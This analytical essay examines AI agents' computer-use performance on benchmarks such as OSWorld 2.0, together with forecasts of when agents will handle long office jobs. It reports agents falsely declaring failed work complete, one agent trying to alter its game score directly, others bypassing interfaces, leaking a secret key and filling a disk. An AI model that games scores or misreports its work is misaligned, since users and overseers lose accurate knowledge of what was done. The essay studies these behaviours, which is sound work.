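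The rough calculation that gave June's best score a time horizon of 20 minutes gives about 40 minutes for Opus 5's lowest strict score and 75 minutes for its highest. METR's November tests put software horizons at about a working week, which is still 30 to 60 times as long. Computer use had improved very fast, but by these figures the gap hadn't obviously narrowed.

### Why the failures must cluster

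Fable 5.1's two scores also reveal something about how it fails. Suppose it had a 77.9% chance of passing each checkpoint, regardless of how it did on the others. It would then finish a job with *n* checkpoints with probability 0.779ⁿ. Setting this equal to its strict score gives

*n* = ln 0.417 ÷ ln 0.779 = 3.5.

The two scores would fit a benchmark with three or four checkpoints per job. OSWorld 2.0 has 27.25 on average, and with that many, the agent would finish

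0.779²⁷·²⁵ = 0.1%

of the jobs, or about one in 900. Jobs with fewer checkpoints than average would raise this figure, but hardly to 41.7%. The same calculation gives 2.6 checkpoints for Opus 4.8 in June and 4.0 for Sai.

The failures must therefore cluster, with some jobs going entirely right and others going wrong in many places. In the jobs that Fable 5.1 didn't finish, its average partial score was

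(77.9 − 41.7) ÷ (100 − 41.7) = 62%,

so it typically missed over a third of the available points.

Part of the explanation is presumably that some jobs are harder. Another part is that one mistake can make an agent fail several checkpoints. In the purchase-order job, a manager sends a message halfway through that raises the limit on hardware purchases from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that misses this message may fill in several rows wrongly. The published averages don't show how much each explanation contributes.

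Clustered failures make fast progress more plausible. If failures were independent, an agent would need to pass 96.8% of checkpoints to finish 41.7% of the jobs. But when one recurring mistake causes many of the failures, correcting it can enable the agent to finish several more jobs at once.

Low strict scores aren't limited to computer use either. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 on the Legal Agent Benchmark, in which the agent reads a law firm's documents and writes what a partner has asked for. The model had a command line and Python but no screen to operate. It met 90.8% of the criteria, but it met all of them on only 19.1% of the tasks, which have a median of 56 criteria each. Here the calculation gives *n* = 17, which is much closer to the actual number of criteria than in OSWorld 2.0, so the failures were spread more evenly across tasks.

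### What the agents got wrong

OSWorld 2.0 concludes from a review of the runs that agents could usually carry out individual actions but lost track of the overall job. They forgot file formats and naming rules from the instructions. They also lost details they had read hundreds of steps earlier, because they had kept those details only in their running reasoning. In the purchase-order job, Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed a late approval for one colleague's request. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a row it should have left alone.

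Agents also guessed when they should have asked. The visa applicant needs to show $18,000 in funds, but the bank certificate shows only $12,000. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete application anyway. In a better run, the agent filled in all nine questionnaires, noticed the shortfall and stopped before signing to ask for a new certificate. The new one arrived in a hidden folder and had the same account number and deposit date as the first, so the agent asked the user about that too.

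The models also often skipped checks. According to the researchers' labels, GPT-5.5 stopped too early or wrongly declared the job done in 83% of its runs, and Opus 4.7 did so in 80%. GPT-5.5 ran out of steps or time in only one run, which explains why a higher limit didn't help it. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. GPT-5.5 produced these labels, including the ones for its own runs, and people then checked them.

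The researchers conclude more specifically that agents are weakest when they must work out information nobody has given them directly or keep up with changes. The scores offer little support for this. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 50.4% on jobs that require working out unstated information, slightly above its overall 49.1%. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each finished three of the ten jobs with mid-task messages, more than twice their overall rates. The researchers argue that such scores can mislead, because an agent may fail before it reaches the difficulty or find a shortcut around it, so they relied instead on a closer reading of where each run went wrong. That approach is reasonable, but it depends more on their judgment.

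An agent can finish a task but do enough harm along the way that an employer might prefer it had stopped halfway. OSWorld 2.0 reports harmful side effects separately from the score. One agent uploaded a software project but included a file that contained a secret access key. Another downloaded 372 megabytes of audio to a machine with 398 megabytes free and filled the disk.

### One model on several tests

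All this concerns computer use alone. To compare it with language tasks, it helps to look at one model on both, so that the difference can't come from choosing a better model for one side. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model in September 2026, includes a table with both kinds of test. The last column below shows what share of the points that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had missed GPT-6 Astra gained:

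| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% | 26% |
| DeepSWE | Coding | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 37.3% | 57.9% | 33% |
| AutomationBench | Business tasks through software interfaces, without a screen | 18.1% | 41.4% | 28% |
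| OSWorld 2.0 | Long computer jobs, partial score | 65.7% | 72.6% | 20% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work with various tools | 53.6% | 59.3% | 12% |

In the fourth column, GPT-6 Astra scores 25 points higher on FrontierMath than on OSWorld 2.0, but the two percentages aren't on the same scale. The FrontierMath score is the share of problems solved, while the OSWorld 2.0 score includes credit for unfinished jobs. OpenAI's table doesn't give a strict score for OSWorld 2.0. Other systems with partial scores of about 68% to 75% had strict scores between 28% and 40%, and a figure in that range would make the gap look much larger.

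The tests also differ in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra scored only 57.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, but that does not mean it is better at office work than at answering questions.

The settings also differ. OpenAI used only the OSWorld 2.0 jobs that work without internet access, and for each test it reported the best score at any level of effort. In OpenAI's run of those jobs with the official grading, Opus 5 scored 70.2%, 2.4 points below GPT-6 Astra. In Anthropic's modified test, Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 by 2.5 points. If those gaps hold across both versions of the test, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, the two leading models of September, were about equally good, despite headline scores of 72.6% and 77.9%.

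Agents' Last Exam is a poor measure of computer use. It covers economically valuable professional work, and an agent can use commands, code, web access and direct connections to software as well as a mouse. *OSWorld 2.0* notes that only 34% of the exam's public tasks name graphical software as the main tool. Scores also depend on the version of the exam. On version 1.1, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Fable 5.2 at 46.9%, both well below the 59.3% that OpenAI reported for an older model.

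The last column of the table avoids some of these problems because it compares two models on the same test. Computer use improved much less than mathematics, but more than coding did on DeepSWE. The average time per OSWorld 2.0 job also fell from about 75 minutes to 40. One upgrade is too little to establish a trend, but this one doesn't show computer use falling behind everything else.

### Paid freelance projects

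The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring what a customer would care about. It gives agents freelance projects that people have paid for, and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

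This score gives no credit for a project that is nearly good enough, so it is more like a strict score than a partial one. It is close to Fable 5.1's strict score on OSWorld 2.0, but only by coincidence, since the two tests contain different work and the index is based on the result instead of how the agent handled the software. The rise shows that a score near zero on long projects can be a bad guide to the following year's score. The rise was also uneven, as Anthropic's results put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%, roughly half of Fable 5.2's score.

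## Whether operating the screen is still the obstacle

An agent may fail to finish an expense claim because it is bad at using the screen or because it is bad at expense claims. The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* are long enough to give agents many chances to fail in either way. By late 2026, the best models could operate ordinary office software almost without error. They still misread things on the screen and often declared flawed work finished, but models also make both kinds of mistake in tasks that don't involve operating a screen.

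### 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint

The clearest evidence comes from the office test that Artificial Analysis published in December 2026. In each of its 52 main tasks, the agent gets a short brief and must edit Office files in a real OneDrive folder, using the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent works from screenshots and acts through clicks, keystrokes and other browser actions. It can't run code, open the files directly or get a text list of what is on the page. Office for the web draws much of its interface as an image, so the numbers in a spreadsheet wouldn't appear even in the page's source.

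In a simple example, the agent's task is to enter the June total in cell C5. It has to read 130, 52 and 18 from the screen, click the cell, type 200 and make sure the file is saved. A script then checks that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells haven't changed. The script gives partial credit, and the grading doesn't use a language model. Most tasks allow 120 turns, or rounds of the agent loop.

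OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Artificial Analysis tried to separate them by making the tasks harder, for example by revising a task until a model failed it. It found no fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use, though it decided for itself which tasks were fair.

Two tasks that require following a drawn line account for all the points Opus 5.5 lost, over 90% of Astra's losses and over 80% of Terra's and Sol's. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100% and the other three at least 99.5%. Opus's average on the two line tasks must therefore have been about

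(52 × 98 − 50 × 100) ÷ 2 = 48%.

Because 98% is rounded, the true average could be anywhere from 35% to 61%. Either way, these models handle menus, cells and text boxes almost perfectly, whereas in 2025 ChatGPT Agent got stuck on a single drop-down menu.

### Misread values

Artificial Analysis also examined why seven models lost points. Misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's losses. Five models, including Terra, Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

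Trying again helps only partly. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items the model got wrong on every attempt.

Misreading is partly an interface problem, because an agent that opens the file with code gets the exact number and can't mistake a 3 for an 8. But models also misread images when they have no interface to operate. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 questions about scientific images and lets them run code and inspect the images closely. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 of the questions (64%) correctly on all three attempts.

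Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) tests agents on work based on architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans. Agents can produce the slides or spreadsheets by running code, but the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, met only 57% of the harder criteria, weighted by importance. Both tests also require expert knowledge, so misreading probably doesn't explain all the lost points, but better control of the mouse wouldn't help with either test.

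### Finding the right button

Models have become much better at locating things on a screen. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) tests whether a model can find a particular item, often a very small one, in high-resolution screenshots of professional software, such as programs for engineering design and video production. When the test came out, the best model found 18.9% of the items. By October 2025, *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) had reached 52.8% with a small model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra without tools, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

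An agent that aimed this well and never corrected a mistake would get 30 clicks in a row right only 10% of the time (0.927³⁰). But most buttons are larger than the ones in this test, and outside the test an agent can zoom in or click again.

OSWorld-Pro, from September 2026, measures how often an agent's clicks help. Wang and colleagues divided 305 tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals each, with each subgoal depending on earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol then judged whether each step made progress on a subgoal. Its judgments of which subgoals an agent had completed matched human labels 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second human reviewer.

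Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of the tasks, compared with its score of 83.4% on OSWorld. The tasks also differ from OSWorld's, so the gap of about eight points doesn't show that its OSWorld score was inflated by that much. They use an average of 3.45 programs instead of 1.34, and some of the programs are rare. The older Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 77.7%.

For Opus 4.8, 92.5% of clicks and 92.6% of keyboard actions made progress on a subgoal. Some of the other clicks may have landed where the model intended but been poor choices. Drags made progress less often, at 74.3%, but that was up from 41.0% with Opus 4.7. Opus 5's worst failures had little to do with aim. In one run, it spent 59 steps on actions irrelevant to its goal.

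Clicking remains a serious obstacle for some weaker models. MiniMax M3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, made progress with only 39.0% of its clicks and sometimes missed the button that closes a window. It scored 75.2% on OSWorld but 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro.

### Why 150 runs failed

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 23 of those verdicts (15.3%) to be wrong. In 16 cases, the script had rejected an acceptable solution, and in the other seven the task was broken. One broken OSWorld task concerned the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. Because the researchers reviewed only failures, they couldn't estimate how often scripts pass bad work. Their reviewers also disagreed. On the 104 runs that two groups of people and two language models all labelled, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged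 from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the reviewer.

After setting aside five unclear cases, they classified the remaining 122 failures by the earliest mistake that made the run unsuccessful:

| Mistake | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, such as ignoring part of the instructions | 43 | 35.2% |
| Checking: repeated an action that had no effect | 36 | 29.5% |
| Checking: stopped too early or missed an error | 12 | 9.8% |
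| Execution: chose the wrong place or control | 9 | 7.4% |
| Execution: other | 8 | 6.6% |
| Other or unclear | 14 | 11.5% |

Planning and checking errors together outnumber execution errors by more than five to one. But that ratio depends on how one classifies the 36 runs in the second row, which include the agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times. Dong and colleagues count these runs as failures to check, but one could also argue that an agent that doesn't notice an unchanged screen is bad at using screens. If the 36 runs count as interface failures, the interface's share rises from 13.9% to 43%, more than planning's share.

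The audit also provides little evidence about the newest models, since 93 of the 150 runs came from a collection published in 2025. It better supports the claim that clicking wasn't the main problem even for older agents.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found more trouble with the interface itself. It examined 80 failed runs in which GPT-5.4 could use only the screen. In 38.7% of them, the model couldn't find or reach the right control. In the other 61.3%, it got the program's procedure wrong, such as by doing things in the wrong order or skipping a confirmation. The second kind of failure is hard to classify, because knowing a program's procedures is part of knowing how to use it.

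### The cost of clicking

An agent may do better without a mouse even if it makes no mistakes using one. Artificial Analysis repeated its office tasks after replacing the browser with tools for running code and viewing images. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, at a third to a half of the cost. The cost per attempt fell from 17 cents to 8.7 cents for Terra and from $2.90 to 94 cents for Opus 5.5.

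The cost gap is larger for longer tasks. Artificial Analysis also built 25 banking tasks, with a median of 10 source files each and a limit of 350 to 900 turns. On these, the browser cost Terra about five times as much as code tools, compared with twice as much on the short tasks. For GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, the browser cost about ten times as much. The cost of resending old screenshots probably explains part of the larger gap. A script can also process ten files almost as easily as one.

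Code has this advantage only if it can do what the task requires. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues had agents do the same 440 desktop tasks using either the screen or a set of ready-made commands for each program, and told them not to get around these restrictions with other code. The best screen-only agent completed 59.1% of the tasks, while the best agent with commands completed 48.2%. The existing commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions checked by the grading scripts. After the researchers added the missing commands, success with commands rose to 69.3%. They had used the grading scripts to identify what was missing, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than a fair score.

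Code works especially well for office files because programmers have long had packages for editing them, but a company's own booking system may be usable only through its screen.

### Tidy briefs and messy folders

The 98% scores apply to the 52 short office tasks, which come with clear briefs. The banking tasks are based on part of another benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, which has 91 tasks spread over four projects that would each take several weeks. Agents have to find what they need among thousands of files, including chat threads, emails and meeting transcripts, so an agent could operate Excel perfectly and still enter the wrong figure. When the benchmark launched, The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

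ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks released in November 2026, gives agents short requests and workspaces full of emails, calendar exports, receipts and PDFs. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that even agents running on the leading models failed to complete about four in ten tasks. Some of the difference from the office test arises because ShellBench counts only fully completed tasks, whereas the office test gives partial credit. But Opus 5.5 scored 100% on 50 of the office tasks, meaning it fully completed them, so much of the difference must come from the tasks themselves.

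### "Done"

The office test also showed that an agent's own report is a poor guide to whether it did the work correctly. The prompt asked agents to finish once they believed the work was complete. Of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, agents declared 349 (87%) done without mentioning any limitation. Some of these reports are understandable, since an agent that misreads a number may see no sign of the error.

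*CURA* (2026) found almost the same rate in a run of 361 computer-use tasks, where 64 of the 71 failures ended with a claim of completion. Agents that work without a screen also claim to have completed tasks they failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents used code to operate everyday apps. Among agents that explicitly signaled completion, 75.8% of failures were false claims of success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on reviewing sets of files. When they left files unread, their reports were misleading in 59% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

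For programming, we can work out how much such a report tells the user. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) found that coding agents reported completion, with no shortcomings, in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed. If half of all steps succeed, the chance that a step succeeded after such a report is

0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.52) = 58%.

The report raises the user's confidence from 50% to 58%, which is too little to justify skipping a check. The agents had time to do better, since for six of the models, the median failed step left at least 77 minutes of its time budget unused.

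Working from screenshots may make false reports of success somewhat more common. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) made web tasks harder, in one case by forging a message that a product return had gone through. Of the runs that the three screen-only agents declared complete, 65% to 94% had failed, compared with 54% to 85% for the six agents that received the page as text. But the ranges overlap, and the screen-only agents declared completion less often.

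### Do agents succeed by avoiding the interface?

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents do well on benchmarks by bypassing the interface, and that their skills don't carry over to real work with graphical software. Steelman Labs is a startup building a rival kind of agent, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its examples are real. When asked to book a hotel suite in OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 ran a script to read the website's code, found the address where the site sends bookings, and submitted the reservation there. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to change its score in a game directly instead of earning it. Epoch AI estimates that nearly half of the original OSWorld needs little or no clicking, which also suggests that agents can do well on benchmarks without making much use of the interface.

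Steelman Labs infers that agents take these routes because they can't use an interface as well as a person can. The office test is a good check on this because it removed the shortcuts, giving models no code tools and no text from inside the documents. The best models still scored 98%, and several lost no points to clicking or typing errors. These models can therefore use the interface, at least in Office, and when they avoid it, that is usually sensible given the cost. Steelman Labs was writing in July about older models, so its explanation may have been right at the time.

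The startup also argues that clicking would be cheaper than these workarounds. Code was cheaper in the office test, but editing a spreadsheet with a standard package is much simpler than working out how an unfamiliar website handles bookings, so the startup could still be right about websites.

The office test can't show whether agents are fast enough for interfaces that move. Steelman Labs points to *WebGames* (Thomas, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a set of over 50 browser challenges designed to be easy for people and hard for agents. It puts people's success rate at over 95%, far above that of the models. Some of the challenges require quick reactions, and an agent that sees one still image at a time is badly suited to these. But few office tasks involve a moving target.

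Nor does the test show how well agents cope with unfamiliar software, since developers have every reason to train them on Excel and Word. OSWorld-Pro gives some evidence here, because 79 of its tasks use versions of Linux or desktop designs that differ from OSWorld's. Wang and colleagues report these scores:

| Model | All tasks | Unfamiliar desktops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 78.5% |
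| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 60.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 10.1% |

With only 79 tasks, differences of a few points could be chance, and these tasks may be harder or easier for other reasons. Still, Sonnet 5 and MiniMax M3 did much worse on the unfamiliar desktops than elsewhere, as Steelman Labs would predict, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 did about equally well on both.

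## What a lag in computer use implies for capability forecasts

In July 2025 METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind software. Forecasters who accepted that figure could still draw very different conclusions. They could delay their dates for capable office agents by two years and change nothing else. They could take it as a warning that one slow skill can hold up everything that depends on it. Or they could decide the lag hardly mattered, because AI might automate AI research first and then close the gap itself.

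### A delay that only moves the dates

Adding two years makes sense if AI keeps improving at computer use as fast as it does at software tasks and doesn't run into an obstacle that software tasks avoid. METR's results gave this some support. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, and suggested that even where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes, horizons might reach days or weeks within five years.

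METR's figures imply a computer-use horizon of about 2 minutes in March 2025. A 40-hour working week is 1,200 times as long, or 10.2 doublings. If the horizon doubled every four months, agents would reach week-long computer tasks in August 2028, 21 months after the software horizon reached about a week in METR's tests. They would get there in autumn 2027 if the horizon doubled every three months, and in spring 2030 if it doubled every six.

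OSWorld 2.0, whose typical job takes a person 96 minutes, allows a check on the early part of this extrapolation. The calculation below is an illustration made with hindsight, not a forecast that anyone published. It starts at 2 minutes in March 2025 and uses METR's formula for the chance of success, with the usual slope of 0.6. If the horizon doubles every four months, then by June 2026, 15 months later, it is

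2 × 2³·⁷⁵ = 27 minutes,

and the chance of finishing a 96-minute job is

1 / (1 + exp(0.6 × log₂(96 / 27))) = 25%.

Here are the results for three doubling times, next to the best strict scores, which count only finished jobs:

| Doubling time | Horizon in June 2026 | Predicted score, June | Predicted score, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 64 minutes | 41% | 56% |
| 4 months | 27 minutes | 25% | 34% |
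| 6 months | 11 minutes | 14% | 17% |
| Actual best score | | 20.6% | 41.7% |

A doubling time of four months comes closest, predicting 4 points too high in June and 7 too low in September. It also predicts 88% on the original OSWorld's short tasks in June, when Claude Fable 5 scored 85%. In early 2025, extending the trend line would have given a much better forecast than concluding that agents lacked some essential ability.

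The match is partly luck. METR's study also gave a larger estimate of the gap, about 100 times, which implies a starting horizon of 1 minute and lowers the two predictions to 15% and 22%. With a slope of 0.3, the predictions would be 37% and 42%, and with a slope of 1.0, they would be 14% and 25%. The calculation also treats every job as 96 minutes long, although some take under 45 minutes and others up to six hours. The human times for the two benchmarks also assume different levels of skill.

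The two actual scores aren't quite comparable either. Taken literally, they imply that the horizon more than tripled in three months, but part of that jump probably came from Anthropic measuring the September score on revised tasks with its own fixes.

Even a perfect match would show only that computer use kept improving at a certain rate, not that other slow skills will too. Tesla's driving system, for example, doubled its horizon about every 20 months, so a forecaster who expected it to stay two years behind software would have been badly wrong.

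### When the slowest skill sets the date

METR said of its own results that an average across skills can hide the skills AI acquires last, and that when AI can automate AI research or the wider economy will probably depend on those skills.

Uncertainty makes the effect larger. Suppose a job needs three skills, and AI has a 50% chance of acquiring each by 2030. If these chances are independent, the chance that AI has all three by then is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so a forecaster who gives the whole job a 50% chance because each skill has a 50% chance is too optimistic. If the same general progress drives all three skills, AI will tend to acquire them together, and the chance will be closer to 50%.

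Epoch AI's essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* applies this kind of reasoning to short tasks. When it came out, METR had estimated that the longest time horizon of any model on software tasks was about an hour, yet people still did most of their ten-minute tasks themselves. The essay gives three main reasons for this.

Time horizons differ widely between domains. The same analysis applied to chess would have given the programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, but this would not have shown whether they could do office work. When the analysis was done, agents completed just over 40% of OSWorld's two-minute tasks.

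Reliability is another factor. METR found that raising the required success rate from 50% to 80%, which increases the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1, shortened the horizon from an hour to about 15 minutes. If every fourfold increase in the odds cuts the horizon to a quarter, the horizon at 99% success (odds of 99:1) is about 36 seconds. The essay calls this a naive extrapolation. People aren't perfectly reliable either. METR's testers succeeded on only about half of the hour-long tasks, though some gave up early because of how METR paid them.

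The essay's most convincing reason is that real tasks require information that better writing can't supply. The right answer to an email about a possible job depends on whether the user wants the job and when they are free. Following up on a conversation requires a record of what people said. A company could give an assistant access to a calendar fairly easily, but recording every conversation in the office would raise serious privacy problems.

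A footnote in the essay predicted that OSWorld scores would pass 85% by the end of 2025. They reached 72.6% that December and 85% the following June, so the forecast was about six months too early, even though the essay argues that benchmarks overstate progress. The rise in scores makes OSWorld a weaker example of a slow domain, but it doesn't address the point about context, because OSWorld's instructions are supposed to contain everything the agent needs.

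### Thirty-five years or fifteen

In early 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, had a debate that centred on how much a bottleneck should delay a forecast. They compared their median dates for economic growth above 5% a year, sustained for a couple of years. Barnett expected this within 10 to 15 years, and Erdil in about 35.

Erdil's main reason was that he saw no trend to extrapolate in what he called agency, the ability to make a plan, carry it out and change it when something unexpected happens. In five years, models had gone from worse than almost any human at competitive programming to among the best, but their agency had improved only slightly. Claude had taken about three days to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, although its training data included countless guides to the game. When something surprising happened, models often treated the game as broken.

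Erdil also described a puzzle in which one of ten files contains a password worth $3, and opening a file costs $1. The first file is worth only 30 cents on average, so the sensible choice is not to play, but models usually started opening files. Because the puzzle requires neither a long memory nor a mouse, this suggested to him that models were missing something other than the ability to work through a long task.

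He also offered an explanation. He estimated that computers needed about 100,000 times as much computing to get from a club chess player's level to a world champion's. Such a wide range of skill among people suggests that evolution never selected for chess. Most people are about equally good at carrying out everyday plans, which suggests that evolution did select for that ability and that it will be hard for machines to match. The argument extends Moravec's paradox, and it applies better to planning than to operating software.

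Barnett accepted most of these limitations but didn't think they would last. AI had mastered game playing in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematical reasoning after that. If only three or four such areas remained and the pattern continued, AI would master the last of them in 10 to 15 years. He also pointed out that when people proposed tests that models couldn't pass, models kept passing them within a year or so.

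Erdil replied that those three successes had taken about nine orders of magnitude more computing power, or about three for each. He expected only a little more than three further orders of magnitude by 2030, enough for perhaps one more area, and he guessed that it wouldn't be agency. He also doubted that anyone could count the remaining areas. Someone in 2010 might also have listed just one or two missing abilities, because the others become visible only once AI is good enough to be held back by them.

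Erdil said that a clear and rapid improvement on a test of agency he could trust would change his mind. He would be impressed if models suddenly got much better at Pokémon, especially at games for which they had no guide. Some of this has happened. The best OSWorld score more than doubled in the following year and a half, and by August 2026 Cotra judged that AI could play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. She thought it couldn't yet match a top player at a new strategy game, but Erdil had set a much lower bar.

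Revenue, which Erdil considered more informative than mathematics scores, also grew faster than he had expected. In November 2023 he thought leading AI companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years. Three of them reached a combined annualised $30.4 billion in about two years. His main reason for a 35-year forecast about economic growth was the lack of a trend to extrapolate. By late 2026 there was one, although none of this refutes the forecast.

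Barnett thought the crux was transfer, meaning how much training on one kind of task improves a model at others. Erdil gave a better than 80% chance that a trillion tokens of records of AI systems making and carrying out plans would be enough to fix the problem, but nobody had such records. Barnett suggested training a model on recordings of people at work until it succeeded sometimes, then using reinforcement learning for the remaining improvement. Erdil called that the most promising route he could see. If they are right, companies can remove the agency bottleneck by spending money on it.

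Patel argued in June 2025 that the biggest obstacle was instead learning on the job. His human editors improved by noticing small things about his audience and his taste, while a model retained nothing after a session ended. He compared working with such a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Without that ability, he thought, existing AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

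Khoja and Hiscott (2025) are more optimistic in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, and expect ordinary research and engineering to be mostly enough to cover what remains. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, argues that computer use breaks down into short subtasks that are easy to check, so developers can train a model on each one. He thought that very reliable clicking and menu navigation would get agents "a lot of the way there". By December 2026 the best models had that reliability in Microsoft Office, but they still failed more than half of the jobs in OSWorld 2.0.

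### If AI research comes first

Slow progress in computer use doesn't delay the automation of work that doesn't require it. AI research consists largely of reading, writing code and interpreting results, so agents might automate it while they are still bad at computer-use tasks such as filing expense claims. The automated researchers could then work on computer use and AI's other weaknesses.

*Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of an interview with the scenario's co-author, describes the reasoning behind his forecast. He extends METR's trend in coding tasks until AI can automate large parts of AI research, which then speeds up further progress. In December 2025, Patel reported a similar argument from people who expected very rapid progress. They had told him that the clumsy training methods of the time were only a means of building a superhuman AI researcher, whose many copies would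 find better methods.

In his reply to Patel's June essay, which Mowshowitz reprints, Kokotajlo said he expected a "superhuman coder" in early 2028, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. He thought this roughly matched Patel's 2028 milestone of doing a small business's taxes. They seriously disagreed only about when AI would be able to learn on the job. Patel expected this in 2032. Kokotajlo expected it by the end of 2028, because he thought the superhuman coder would speed up research so much that advances otherwise due in 2032 would arrive within the year.

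To fit roughly four and a half years of progress into less than one, research would have to run about five times as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies to this question, gives an idea of what that requires. If AI makes a share *p* of the work 100 times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

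1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ 100).

If *p* is one half, research goes only twice as fast. A fivefold speed-up requires *p* to be about 81%. Kokotajlo's forecast therefore depends on AI greatly speeding up about four fifths of the research process, though people could still do the rest at their usual pace. If writing and running code makes up less than four fifths of the process, AI would also have to handle some of the more open-ended work, such as choosing what to test, and the bottleneck would be research judgment instead of computer use.

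His rough match between coding and taxes also looks doubtful now. By November 2026 software horizons had reached about a working week, while the best scores on OSWorld 2.0 suggested a computer-use horizon of around an hour. This gap supports the idea that coding will come first, but it is also a reason not to use progress in coding to predict when an agent will be able to do taxes.

### Two rejected papers

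In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do the research itself. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to the NeurIPS conference but hadn't yet published them, so an agent couldn't look up the results. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and access to the web. The researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

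The agents did all of the engineering without help. Both papers were clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed good ideas, similar to those of the original researchers, but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. When automated reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of doing better experiments.

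Some of the failures closely resemble those in OSWorld 2.0. The agents stopped with hours left and less than half of their model-use budget spent, although their papers didn't meet their own standard. They also forgot instructions, and both papers broke the conference's formatting rules. Agents in OSWorld 2.0 had likewise stopped too early and lost track of file formats and naming rules. If the same weaknesses hold back both kinds of work, AI research can't avoid them, and a lag on long computer jobs would be an early sign of trouble with long research projects, even ones that involve no clicking.

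The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Several of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which they acknowledge as a possible bias. The researchers repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, and nearly all the same failures occurred. But developers have since replaced both models, and scores on other long tasks have risen quickly from one model to the next.

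### Predicting agents from general ability

All of these inferences depend on how closely different abilities move together. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to predict agents' scores from a single measure of general ability. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Their method has two steps:

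rating = *c* × release date + *d*,

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*e* × rating + *f*))).

The first step fits a straight line through the best models' ratings over time. The second fits an S-shaped curve that turns a rating into a benchmark score, using parameters *e* and *f* that differ for each benchmark.

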